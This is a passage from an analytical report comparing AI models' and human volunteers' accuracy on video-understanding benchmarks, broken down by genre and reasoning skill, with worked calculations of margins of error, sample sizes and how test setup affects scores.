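| Claude Opus 5, fixed input | 56.8 | −1.8 |
| Human volunteers | 55.0 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 54.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with tools | 22.5 | 32.5 |
| Best open model (Molmo2-8B), fixed input | 19.0 | 36.0 |

All nine open models score below 20%. They have at most about 8 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the largest open models would do.

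The volunteers, the models with tools and the models with fixed input did not all answer the same questions. Claude Opus 5 with fixed input answered all 840 and got 477 right. The volunteers probably answered a sample of 100 or 200. The logs of the runs with tools cover 754 questions, and the published scores also fit a total smaller than 840. For example, GPT-6 Astra could not have scored its published 75.4% on perception if it had answered all 210 perception questions, because 158 right answers would give 75.2% and 159 would give 75.7%.

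The missing 86 questions can't account for GPT-6 Astra's lead. It answered about 598 of 754 questions correctly, or 79.3%. If it had failed the other 86, it would have scored 71.2% on the full set, still 16 points ahead of the volunteers. In the same worst case, Claude Fable 5.1 would have scored 64% and Claude Opus 5 63%, which is 8 or 9 points above the human score. That human score has a margin of error of 7 to 10 points, so the two Claude models' lead is probably real but less certain than GPT-6 Astra's.

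The two Gemini scores seem to come from much smaller samples. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are consistent with 145 right answers out of 265. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 20%, 30%, 10% and 30% in the four groups of questions, which is consistent with ten questions per group. That would mean 9 right answers out of 40, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 38%.

The share of the human margin isn't a reliable measure on this test, because people scored only about 25 points above chance, with an error of up to 10 points either way. With an average chance level of 29.7%, GPT-6 Astra's share would be (79.3 − 29.7) / (55.0 − 29.7), or 196%, but it could be anywhere from 140% to more than 300%. Chance is also a poor baseline here, since volunteers who saw only the text scored well below it.

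### Older tests near their ceiling

Some earlier tests leave little room for improvement. Video-MME has 2,700 questions about 900 videos and can be run with or without subtitles, according to Epoch AI's *Video MME* page. Google reported a score of 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 in 2025, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI has since reported 90.0% for its Kimi K3. A developer has reported 82.1% on MMVU, the test of specialist knowledge.

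On MMVU, the model scores about 5 points below experts who could look things up and more than 30 points above experts who worked from memory. Video-MME has no standard human score, so it isn't clear whether 90.0% is above or below what a careful person would get.

That second comparison measures knowledge more than video understanding. In the audit by Song and colleagues, a model that saw no images correctly answered about 57% of a sample of MMVU's multiple-choice questions, similar to its result on Video-MME.

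Developers' scores are also hard to compare with one another. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, surveyed companies' published scores and found that the companies choose different tests and run them differently. Leading developers had stopped reporting results on older text tests such as MMLU, where strong models all score near the top. If they also drop Video-MME, it will stop being useful for tracking progress before anyone establishes a human score for it.

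The Perception Test, which has an annual competition, has a human baseline of 91.4%, reported in 2023. In *Perception Test 2026* (2026), the winning entry scored 92.2% on the original questions, about level with people, though not necessarily on the same videos. The winner used a general model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, without training it for the test. The winner instructed the model to extract the evidence before comparing the options, and varied the number of frames by question type.

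### Progress on the same questions

The best evidence of progress comes from tests that stayed the same while the models changed. The Perception Test is the clearest case:

| Best accuracy on the Perception Test (%) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 83.7 | 92.2 |
| Questions added in 2025 | 65.4 | 86.2 |

The error rate fell by about half on the original questions and by 60% on the newer ones. The test asks each of its 141 questions about many videos. The winner scored above 95% on 36 of these questions in 2025 and on 66 in 2026, while the number with an accuracy of 50% or less fell from 14 to 2. These are large gains for one year, but they come from competition entries, and people who enter every year also learn which instructions and frame rates suit the competition.

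*Video-MME-v2* allows a similar comparison between generations of one company's models, because its authors tested old and new Qwen models on the same questions. All four scores here are with subtitles:

1. Qwen2.5-VL, with 64 frames, scored 38.9%.
2. Qwen3.5-397B, with 64 frames and thinking off, scored 42.1%.
3. With thinking on, it scored 48.9%.
4. With thinking on and 512 frames, it scored 55.9%.

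The gap between the models and people fell from 56 points to 39. Only about 3 of those 17 points came from using the newer model under the same conditions. Thinking accounted for 7 and the extra frames for another 7, though the split might be different if the frames were added before thinking.

The gain is still real. Extra frames barely helped Qwen2.5-VL on MINERVA, so part of the improvement is in how well models use long inputs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of K3, reached 54.4% with 64 frames, so the leading Chinese models were close together.

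Published MINERVA scores don't yet show such an improvement. Yang and colleagues' system scored 65.7% in 2026, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier, but it used different input and was tested on fewer questions, so its score doesn't measure the best that models could do. There appear to be no published scores on MINERVA or *Video-MME-v2* for the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

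Other recent results don't supply the missing evidence. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) reports scores of 72.6 to 76.3 on video understanding for several frontier models, but it compares them with a specialised model, not with people. *VLX-VR* (2026) tests a newer model on MINERVA and reuses the human score of 92.5%. The paper calls this score a reference point rather than an upper limit, since people and the model worked under different conditions.

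### What comes from the questions, the people and the setup

People scored 26.3 points higher than the best model on MINERVA but 24.3 points lower on Video-Index, a change of 50.6 points. The best model's accuracy was 13.1 points higher on Video-Index, and human accuracy was 37.5 points lower. About three-quarters of the change therefore comes from the lower human score, which reflects harder questions and perhaps less effort by the volunteers.

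The 13.1-point rise probably understates how much the models improved, because they were also tested on the harder questions. With fixed input, selecting the harder questions lowered Claude Opus 5's score by about 10 points.

Following a single model from test to test shows how much the questions matter. VideoLLaMA3 took all of these:

| VideoLLaMA3 | Accuracy (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered sample from 107 benchmarks | 49.5 | not reported |
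| MINERVA | 35.9 | 20 |
| *Video-MME-v2* | 30.6 | 12.5 |
| Video-Index | 12.4 | 29.7 |

If Nagrani and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter version as the other two teams, none of this variation comes from a change in the model. Some of it comes from the number of frames, which was at most 180 on MINERVA and 64 on *Video-MME-v2*, but most must come from the choice of questions and the number of options.

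Using the share of the human margin removes part of the variation. Relative to people, MINERVA and *Video-MME-v2* seem about equally hard for VideoLLaMA3, whose share is 22% on both. MINERVA seems harder for Qwen2.5-VL, whose share is 21% there and 32% on *Video-MME-v2*. The share can therefore differ by 10 points between two tests without any progress in the models.

Selecting hard questions also widens the gap between models. Claude Opus 5 led InternVideo2.5 by 17 points on the unfiltered sample and by 44 points on Video-Index, with the same kind of fixed input. Both models were less accurate on Video-Index, but InternVideo2.5 dropped far more because the filters had removed questions that small models could answer. Video-Index results alone would therefore greatly overstate Claude's lead on ordinary questions about videos.

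The test setup can affect scores as much as a new generation of models does. Tools raised Claude Opus 5's score on Video-Index by 14 to 20 points. On *Video-MME-v2*, GPT-5 received only 50 frames per video, about one every 12 seconds, while Gemini 3 Pro received one per second. This difference explains part of the 10.5-point gap between them.

The amount of reasoning that testers allow is another such choice. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested three models on 522 tasks, 234 of them with video, at several levels of reasoning effort. Going from the lowest to the highest level changed accuracy as follows:

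| Change in accuracy (points) | Temporal | Physical | Social | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +8.2 | +12.5 | +15.5 | +7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +6.7 | +9.1 | +0.9 | +4.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.7 | +5.7 | +3.6 | −1.0 |

Changing the effort setting shifts GPT-6 Astra's score by about as much as a year of progress on the original Perception Test questions, and sometimes by nearly twice as much. It hardly affects Gemini 3.8 Flash's score. Two teams testing the same pair of models on the same questions, but at different effort levels, could disagree by 10 points about the gap between the models, or between either model and people.

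## The gap by video genre

Gemini 2.5 Pro trails humans on MINERVA by an average of 26 points over fourteen genres. The gap ranges from 13 points on videos about technology and AI to 42 points on maths lectures. Twelve of the genres have fewer than 125 questions each, so part of that spread is due to chance.

Nagrani and colleagues give the genre scores as percentages without the number of questions, but the percentages are precise enough to calculate it. On maths, people scored 90.70% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.84%, which correspond to 39 and 21 right answers out of 43, the smallest total that fits both scores. The same calculation gives a total for every other genre, and the fourteen totals add up to exactly 1,515.

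| Genre | Questions | People (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Gap (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 43 | 90.7 | 48.8 | 41.9 | ±17 |
| Animals | 121 | 88.4 | 47.1 | 41.3 | ±11 |
| Tennis | 61 | 95.1 | 55.7 | 39.3 | ±14 |
| Other sports | 84 | 95.2 | 57.1 | 38.1 | ±12 |
| Basketball | 62 | 95.2 | 58.1 | 37.1 | ±13 |
| Chess | 110 | 92.7 | 56.4 | 36.4 | ±10 |
| Other board games | 141 | 95.7 | 66.0 | 29.8 | ±9 |
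| Travel | 104 | 91.3 | 65.4 | 26.0 | ±11 |
| Cooking | 88 | 85.2 | 60.2 | 25.0 | ±13 |
| Motorsports | 48 | 95.8 | 72.9 | 22.9 | ±14 |
| How-to | 82 | 80.5 | 59.8 | 20.7 | ±14 |
| Short films | 484 | 97.3 | 76.7 | 20.7 | ±4 |
| Physics | 49 | 81.6 | 61.2 | 20.4 | ±17 |
| Technology and AI | 38 | 76.3 | 63.2 | 13.2 | ±20 |

For people and GPT-4.1, the correct answers across genres add up to the published overall scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they total 981, or 64.75%, rather than the published 66.2%. This nearly matches the model's 64.7% with 256 frames, so the genre scores probably come from that run rather than the one with 1,024 frames. The average gap in the table is therefore 27.8 points, slightly more than the headline gap. Nagrani and colleagues kept the same genre scores in the conference version.

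### How much of the spread is luck

If h and m are the shares of questions that people and the model get right, and n is the number of questions, the 95% margin for a gap in the table is approximately

1.96 × √((h(1 − h) + m(1 − m)) / n)

For maths, the margin of error is 1.96 × √((0.084 + 0.250) / 43), or 17 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 25 to 59 points. For technology and AI, the interval runs from −7 to 34, so people may not be ahead at all. The formula assumes that people's mistakes are independent of the model's. The two probably miss some of the same questions, but this makes little difference. If the model missed all four of the maths questions that people missed, the margin would fall to 15 points.

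The difference between two genres' gaps has a margin of √(a² + b²), where a and b are the margins of the individual gaps. The gaps for animals and short films differ by 20.7 points, with a margin of √(10.6² + 4.0²) = 11.3, so the difference is probably real. The gaps for maths and animals differ by half a point, well within the margin of 20. Checking whether two intervals overlap is a poor substitute for this calculation. The intervals for basketball (24 to 50) and short films (17 to 25) overlap slightly, but the gaps differ by 16.4 ± 14.0, a range that excludes zero.

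Fourteen genres make 91 pairs, though, and even if all the true gaps were equal, four or five pairs would appear to differ by chance. A stricter test that allows for 91 comparisons requires a difference of about 3.5 standard errors instead of 1.96. The difference between animals and short films barely passes, and no other pair does.

The true margins are wider still because several questions are about the same video. The 43 maths questions come from about six videos and the 121 animal questions from about 18. If k is the number of questions per video and r is the correlation between results on two questions about the same video, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (k − 1)r). If k is 6.8 and r is 0.1, though that value of r is a guess, the factor is 1.26 and the margin for maths rises from 17 points to 22. Animals and short films would still differ by more than their combined margin of 14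 points, but they would no longer pass the stricter test.

Most of the evidence that the gap varies by genre comes from short films. A chi-squared test on all fourteen gaps gives a statistic of 35.4, well above 22.4, the value it would exceed only 5% of the time if the true gaps were equal. Without short films, the statistic is 19.5, below the corresponding threshold of 21.0. Chance alone could therefore explain the differences among the other thirteen gaps, even before allowing for clusters.

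### Four larger groups

Estimates of the gap are more reliable for larger groups of videos, so the following gaps combine the correct answers within each of MINERVA's four broad groups, with technology and AI counted as lectures.

| Gap (points) | Questions | People (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | InternVideo2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports and board games | 506 | 94.9 | 34.0 | 45.5 | 62.1 | 63.4 |
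| Lifestyle | 395 | 86.8 | 29.4 | 42.0 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| Lectures | 130 | 83.1 | 25.4 | 37.7 | 53.8 | 54.6 |
| Short films | 484 | 97.3 | 20.7 | 28.7 | 50.2 | 49.2 |

The most reliable genre result on MINERVA is probably that all four models have their widest gap on sports and board games and their narrowest on short films. The models share the questions and the human answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. But for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap is 13 points wider on sports and board games than on short films, with a margin of error of 6 points, or about 8 with the same allowance for clusters.

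Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on sports and games than on lifestyle videos, answering 61% of the questions correctly compared with 57%. Its gap with people is still wider on sports and games because people scored 95% there and 87% on lifestyle videos.

Low human scores also account for some of the narrowest gaps. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 20 or 21 points behind people on physics, how-to videos and short films, but it scored 77% on short films and only about 60% on the other two. People scored 80.5% on how-to videos. If they had scored 95%, the gap would be 35 points. Whether the model is relatively good at how-to videos depends on why people missed so many of those questions.

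The results are similar when measured as a share of the human margin. Gemini 2.5 Pro reaches 73% of that margin on short films and about 66% on physics and how-to videos, but only 40% on animals and 41% on maths.

### The widest genre for each model

The other three models have their widest gaps in different places. This table gives each model's accuracy, with the gap in brackets.

| Genre | GPT-4.1 | InternVideo2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
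|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 48.8 (41.9) | 25.6 (65.1) | 39.5 (51.2) |
| Animals | 41.3 (47.1) | 23.1 (65.3) | 19.0 (69.4) |
| Tennis | 36.1 (59.0) | 27.9 (67.2) | 27.9 (67.2) |
| Other sports | 50.0 (45.2) | 39.3 (56.0) | 29.8 (65.5) |
| Basketball | 61.3 (33.9) | 41.9 (53.2) | 40.3 (54.8) |
| Chess | 47.3 (45.5) | 27.3 (65.5) | 21.8 (70.9) |
| Other board games | 44.7 (51.1) | 29.8 (66.0) | 34.0 (61.7) |
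| Travel | 45.2 (46.2) | 26.0 (65.4) | 30.8 (60.6) |
| Cooking | 44.3 (40.9) | 29.5 (55.7) | 30.7 (54.5) |
| Motorsports | 68.8 (27.1) | 37.5 (58.3) | 41.7 (54.2) |
| How-to | 50.0 (30.5) | 32.9 (47.6) | 31.7 (48.8) |
| Short films | 68.6 (28.7) | 47.1 (50.2) | 48.1 (49.2) |
| Physics | 38.8 (42.9) | 32.7 (49.0) | 16.3 (65.3) |
| Technology and AI | 50.0 (26.3) | 28.9 (47.4) | 31.6 (44.7) |

GPT-4.1 and InternVideo2.5 both have their widest gap on tennis, but InternVideo2.5's gaps on five other genres are within about 2 points of that, so the order of those six genres isn't meaningful. Qwen2.5-VL has its widest gap on chess, where it scored 21.8%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. A model that guesses every answer has a gap equal to the human score minus 20 points, so for weak models, the size of a genre's gap depends largely on how well people do.

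Judged by accuracy, animals is a much better candidate than maths for the video genre models struggle with most. It is the lowest or second-lowest genre for six of the seven models with published genre scores. The exception is GPT-4.1, which did worse on tennis and physics. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy is 29% on animals and 38% on maths, which ranks in the middle of the genres. Nagrani and colleagues write that models struggle most on maths videos, but maths is not the lowest-scoring genre for any of the seven, and Qwen2.5-VL did better on it than on ten other genres. Maths is, however, the genre where Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap with humans is widest.

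### Sport

When a model sees 256 frames from a video of average length, a tennis ball can cross the net about twice between frames, so the model can't follow a rally. This may explain part of the wide gap on ball sports, but no one has published genre scores for different numbers of frames, which would test it.

The overall scores suggest a rough limit on how much extra frames helped with sports. With 1,024 frames, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 22 more questions right overall than the genre table shows. Tennis, basketball and other sports have 207 questions in total, so if all 22 extra correct answers were in those three genres, the gap there would fall from 38 points to 28. The extra frames could have helped more than that only if the model got worse on other genres.

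Motorsports don't fit this explanation well. The cars are fast, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73%, only 23 points below humans. Race broadcasts usually show the running order on screen, which may make up for the missing frames. Image resolution could also matter. On tennis, GPT-4.1 scored 36% with low-resolution images, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56%, apparently with the same number of frames. Many sports questions also require counting, which may contribute to the gap.

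A test with ten sports provides more direct evidence. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Camera*, collected 1,022 incidents, each filmed from two to five angles, and wrote 3,015 questions from the official referees' reports. They then gave Qwen3-VL-30B different kinds of help:

| Accuracy of Qwen3-VL-30B (%) | Recognizing actions | Events and rules | Referee's decision | All |
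|---|---|---|---|---|
| All camera angles | 42.6 | 52.4 | 30.0 | 43.3 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 39.8 | 44.5 | 29.2 | 39.3 |
| With written guidance on the sport | 43.6 | 56.7 | 31.8 | 45.4 |
| With annotated actions and contact | 88.7 | 61.1 | 38.2 | 65.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is perception, not logic or knowledge of the sport. The 21.7-point gain from the annotations supports this, but about three-quarters of it comes from the questions on recognizing actions. An annotation that names the action nearly gives away the answer to "what did the defender do?" On questions about the referee's decision, the model still got only 38% right with the annotations, so better perception alone would evidently not be enough there.

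*RefereeBench* (2026), a test with 6,475 questions about 11 sports, attributes more of the models' errors to difficulty with the rules. Models could often identify an incident and the players involved, but they had trouble applying the rules and finding the right moment, and they often called fouls in clips of normal play. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 60%.

Neither result measures a gap between models and people. Chen and colleagues' main results compare models only with one another. The researchers also deliberately favoured incidents that spectators argue about, so a model that scores 60% could be well behind an experienced referee but level with a typical fan.

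### Chess and other board games

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 10 points lower on chess than on other board games, though the difference is within the margin of error. If the difference is real, chess may be harder than games with fewer or larger pieces because it starts with 32 pieces on 64 squares, and misreading one piece can change the answer to a question about the position. The model might also identify the pieces correctly and then reason badly about the position.

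Chen and colleagues' method would separate these two explanations. A tester could give the model the correct position in chess notation along with the frames. If accuracy on the chess questions rose close to the human 93%, reading the board would be the main problem.

### Animals

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered fewer than half of MINERVA's animal questions correctly. Animals don't talk, so the transcript may contain little about what happens. Recognising their behaviour also depends on noticing small movements, which a model may miss. These results don't distinguish between the two explanations, but a test about dogs offers some evidence on both.

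*K9-Bench* (Attarde, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,744 questions about 907 videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.1% with one frame per second and no sound, and 41.9% with sound. The small gain suggests that missing sound isn't the main problem, although the team had removed references to sounds and speakers from the questions, which would limit the gain. Without sound, the model did worst on the order of actions (36.0%) and posture (37.7%), and best on cause and effect (44.7%). These scores fit the explanation about small movements, as does the team's review of 105 answers. Misread visual cues, such as ear or tail position, accounted for 48% of the errors in that review.

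The 40.1% is not directly comparable with scores on MINERVA because the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from the five options. A program marked an answer correct if its meaning was similar enough to that of the right option and no decoy was closer. A correct but unusually worded answer could fail this check, and the usual chance level of 20% doesn't apply.

Attarde and colleagues also had three people answer 100 of the questions in their own words, and GPT-4o rated the accuracy of the answers from 0 to 100. People averaged 69.9, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with sound, averaged 63.9. This 6-point gap is not directly comparable with the 41-point gap on MINERVA, because it is a difference in average ratings, in which a partly correct answer earns some credit. The reference answers may also favour Gemini 2.5 Pro, because a related model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, generated them. A person who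 correctly described a different detail of the dog's behaviour could lose marks.

### Stories, speech and music

Short films have the narrowest gap among the genres on which people did well. In many films the dialogue conveys much of the plot, and the transcript supplies it as text. Plot developments also tend to last longer than a tennis stroke, so widely spaced frames are more likely to show them. Scoring each genre with and without the transcript would show how much the dialogue matters, but the published comparison covers only the whole test.

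Evidence from another test suggests that speech does help. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVideoBench*, divided 1,000 four-option questions by the kind of sound involved:

| Accuracy (%) | Speech (762 questions) | Other sounds (147) | Music (91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.1 | 55.2 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.7 | 57.7 | 38.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43.2 | 40.3 | 29.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no sound | 31.0 | 36.7 | 25.3 |

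Without sound, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 12 points lower on the speech questions and about 4 points lower on each of the other categories. Music was the hardest category for all three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23 points lower on music than on speech, a difference unlikely to be due to chance because the margin of error on its music score is about 10 points. The difference seems to be half as large for Gemini 3 Pro, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because there are only 91 music questions.

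People scored 82.7% overall on *OmniVideoBench*, 23.8 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro and 20.9 above Gemini 3 Pro. *OmniVideoBench* doesn't report human scores for each kind of sound, so the gap on music is unknown. That gap would also depend heavily on who answered, because two music experts handled the questions that required musical knowledge and ordinary listeners might have done much worse.

Recent models can score very high on questions about films and television series. *StoryVideoQA* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 363,000 five-option questions about three series and 78 films. On a subset of 6,927 questions that people had checked, Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 85.4%.

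Accuracy differed little between television and film, even though the films average more than two hours and the episodes 27 minutes. Across 13 older models, average accuracy on questions about what happens on screen was 38.3% for television and 41.8% for films. On questions that require inference, it was 49.3% for television and 47.9% for films.

These scores are weak evidence that stories are easy for models in general. VideoLLaMA3 scored 76.3% on the full set but 48.6% on MINERVA's short films. This 28-point difference within one broad genre is larger than the difference between its best and worst genres on MINERVA. The suspense films in another test, *Video-Holmes*, are also hard for models.

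How the questions were written probably explains much of the difference. A model wrote the *StoryVideoQA* questions from scripts and subtitles, so they cover what words can convey. The titles, which include *Friends*, *Game of Thrones* and *The Shawshank Redemption*, are also famous, unlike MINERVA's short films, and a model could know their plots from its training data.

In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, adding dialogue raised accuracy modestly, from 80.2% to 83.8%. The system they used turns frames into written descriptions and passes the relevant ones to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding face recognition, which supplies the characters' names, helped about as much. Dialogue might matter more with less familiar stories, since the model would have no other way to learn the plot.

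## The gap by reasoning skill

Among MINERVA's thirteen skills, Gemini 2.5 Pro is furthest behind people on counting (34 points) and closest to them on goal reasoning (15 points). Nagrani and colleagues don't give the number of questions for each skill, but it can be calculated from the percentages, as it was for the genres. The margins of error use the same formula as before.

| Skill tag | Questions | People (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Gap (points) | Margin of error |
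|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 540 | 86.1 | 51.7 | 34.4 | ±5 |
| Situational awareness | 249 | 95.6 | 62.7 | 32.9 | ±7 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 101 | 88.1 | 55.4 | 32.7 | ±12 |
| Temporal reasoning | 657 | 93.2 | 61.2 | 32.0 | ±4 |
| Spatial perception | 292 | 94.9 | 63.4 | 31.5 | ±6 |
| Event occurrence | 539 | 93.7 | 62.7 | 31.0 | ±5 |
| State changes | 61 | 88.5 | 59.0 | 29.5 | ±15 |
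| Numerical reasoning | 261 | 87.4 | 59.4 | 28.0 | ±7 |
| Object recognition | 810 | 91.0 | 65.4 | 25.6 | ±4 |
| Listening | 400 | 92.0 | 67.5 | 24.5 | ±5 |
| Cause and effect | 92 | 93.5 | 69.6 | 23.9 | ±11 |
| Reading | 441 | 92.5 | 71.0 | 21.5 | ±5 |
| Goal reasoning | 40 | 92.5 | 77.5 | 15.0 | ±15 |

The totals add up to 4,483 tags, or about three per question. The tagging appears to be incomplete. According to Nagrani and colleagues, almost every question requires temporal reasoning and object recognition, but the scores are consistent with only 657 of the 1,515 questions being tagged for temporal reasoning and 810 for object recognition. Raters may have left out skills that seemed obvious, so a question can require a skill it isn't tagged with.

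### Lowest accuracy and widest gap

Gemini 2.5 Pro's third-lowest accuracy is on state changes, but that skill ranks only seventh by gap because people also find it harder than most of the other skills. The model is less accurate on five other skills than on situational awareness, yet situational awareness has the second-widest gap because people score 95.6% on it, their best result.

Nagrani and colleagues write that models do worst on counting, then counterfactuals and state changes. That order matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy but not its gaps with humans. Counting is the model's weakest skill by all three measures. The model reaches 48% of the human margin on counting, 52% on counterfactuals, and 56% or 57% on temporal reasoning, situational awareness and state changes.

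The other three models have these gaps:

| Gap (points) | GPT-4.1 | InternVideo2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 46.1 | 57.2 | 62.0 |
| Situational awareness | 38.6 | 58.2 | 55.8 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 43.6 | 62.4 | 58.4 |
| Temporal reasoning | 41.9 | 60.1 | 60.3 |
| Spatial perception | 39.7 | 55.5 | 61.0 |
| Event occurrence | 41.9 | 58.3 | 60.3 |
| State changes | 31.1 | 52.5 | 54.1 |
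| Numerical reasoning | 46.0 | 63.2 | 60.5 |
| Object recognition | 37.7 | 54.3 | 56.8 |
| Listening | 36.5 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Cause and effect | 27.2 | 59.8 | 48.9 |
| Reading | 36.1 | 59.0 | 53.3 |
| Goal reasoning | 30.0 | 50.0 | 47.5 |

GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL also have their widest gaps on counting, though GPT-4.1's gap on numerical reasoning is practically the same. InternVideo2.5's gap is widest on numerical reasoning, where it scores 24.1%, close to what guessing would give.

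GPT-4.1 almost matches Gemini 2.5 Pro on state changes (57.4% vs. 59.0%) but is 18 points behind it on numerical reasoning and 15 behind on reading. The low image resolution in GPT-4.1's test may be part of the reason.

### What overlapping tags hide

A model that miscounts the passes in the basketball question about Pampanga also loses marks for reading, even if it read the scoreboard correctly. Each row in the table is therefore the average score on questions that involve a skill, which also depends on whatever else those questions require.

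One improvement is to compare the questions that have a tag with all those that don't. The published totals allow this if the skill scores come from the same run of Gemini 2.5 Pro as the genre scores. Only three tags then show a difference larger than its margin of error:

| | Gap with the tag | Gap without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 34.4 | 24.1 | +10.3 ± 6.0 |
| Temporal reasoning | 32.0 | 24.6 | +7.4 ± 5.5 |
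| Reading | 21.5 | 30.4 | −8.8 ± 5.9 |

After correcting for thirteen comparisons, the result for counting is still clearly statistically significant, the result for reading is barely significant, and the result for temporal reasoning is not significant. Goal reasoning has the narrowest gap, but it has too few questions for its result to be significant even without the correction.

Counting is hard for people too. On MINERVA, they missed 75 of the 540 questions that involve counting and 38 of the other 975, so counting questions account for two-thirds of human errors.

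This comparison still can't separate the effects of counting and temporal reasoning. If the gap were 34.4 points on every kind of counting question and 24.1 on everything else, temporal reasoning questions would have a gap of 32 points if about three-quarters of them also involved counting, even if temporal reasoning added no difficulty of its own.

To separate the two, a researcher would need to know which questions each model and person got right. A suitable analysis is a logistic regression:

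log(p / (1 − p)) = a + Σ bₖxₖ + M × (c + Σ dₖxₖ)

Here p is the probability of a right answer, xₖ is 1 if the question has tag k and 0 if not, and M is 1 for the model and 0 for people. The number dₖ estimates how much tag k adds to the model's disadvantage when the other tags stay the same. The analysis should also allow for several questions sharing a video. With only 40 questions on goal reasoning, it would still reveal little about that skill, and missing tags would make the results less clear.

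A more direct method is to ask about one step at a time. If people and models answered separate questions about finding the play, reading the scoreboard and counting the passes, comparing their scores on each would show where the models go wrong.

### How one mistake changes a count

One MINERVA question asks how many shots the goalkeepers saved in a match, not including replays. The question's writer found ten saves in the video. Four of them are replays, at 00:17, 00:27, 01:40 and 01:45. The other six, at 00:16, 00:23, 00:25, 01:01, 01:37 and 02:05, are separate saves, so the answer is six.

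| What the viewer does | Count |
|---|---|
| Finds all six saves and ignores the replays | 6 |
| Misses the save at 01:01 | 5 |
| Takes the replay at 01:40 for a new save | 7 |
| Makes both of these mistakes | 6 |
| Counts every save shown | 10 |

Suppose a model handles each of the ten moments correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. It gets the right total when the number of saves it misses equals the number of replays it counts. If k is that number, the probability is

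Σ [C(6,k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁶⁻ᵏ] × [C(4,k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁴⁻ᵏ]

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The sum is 46%, made up of 35% with no mistakes and 11% with mistakes that cancel out. A person who handles each moment correctly 98% of the time gets the right total 83% of the time. A difference of 8 points per moment thus becomes 37 points on the final answer.

Mistakes can also cancel out, so a correct total is weak evidence of careful counting. Qwen2.5-VL answered this question correctly, but only one of the five times it gave for saves, 00:25, is on the writer's list.

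Multiple-choice options can help or hurt a model's counting. If a model counts ten saves and ten is not an option, the mismatch reveals an error and may lead the model to check whether it counted replays. If the count is off by one, the wrong number is probably among the options, so they don't reveal the error.

### Counting in long videos

The gap in counting is much wider on EC-Bench, which is built from 152 videos of more than half an hour (Tsuchiya, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting*). People gave the exact number for 83.0% of the counting questions they tried, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so for 23.7%.

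EC-Bench has no answer options. Its 841 counting questions require a number, and another 858 require a list, such as all the instruments that the participants play. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions and answers. Fourteen professional annotators checked the drafts and corrected 61% of them, which is a good reason not to rely on a model alone to write such questions.

The counting questions fall into six categories:

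| Category | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel events | yellow cards in a whole match | 18.3 | 18.0 |
| Causal events | games AlphaGo won against Lee Sedol | 33.3 | 34.6 |
| Speech and audio | times that characters say "thank you" | 14.1 | 15.4 |
| Appearance | times that a certain logo is on screen | 17.6 | 20.2 |
| Spatial | types of vegetable in a basket | 31.7 | 26.4 |
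| Conditional | drones flying, after minute 5 and in China | 27.3 | 21.8 |

Most of these scores are between 15% and 35%. With about 100 questions per category, each score has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points, so the difference between speech and causal events is probably real, but most of the smaller differences may not be. The AlphaGo example also shows that a model doesn't always need to watch the video, since the result of that match (four games to one) is famous and the model could know it from its training data.

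The models apparently didn't answer all 841 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores are consistent with 146 right answers out of 615, and GPT-4.1's with 146 out of 631. This hardly affects the comparison with people, because Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored only 44% even if it had answered all the missing questions correctly.

The paper reports the human score to two decimals, but the score is less precise than that. People answered 117 questions, split about evenly between counting and listing, so the margin of error for counting is about 10 points either way.

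The answer format explains some of the difference between the gaps on EC-Bench and MINERVA. If people and Gemini 2.5 Pro guess at random among five options whenever they can't work out the answer, MINERVA's counting scores imply that people can answer 83% of the questions without guessing and Gemini 2.5 Pro can answer 40%. That is a gap of 43 points, compared with 59 on EC-Bench.

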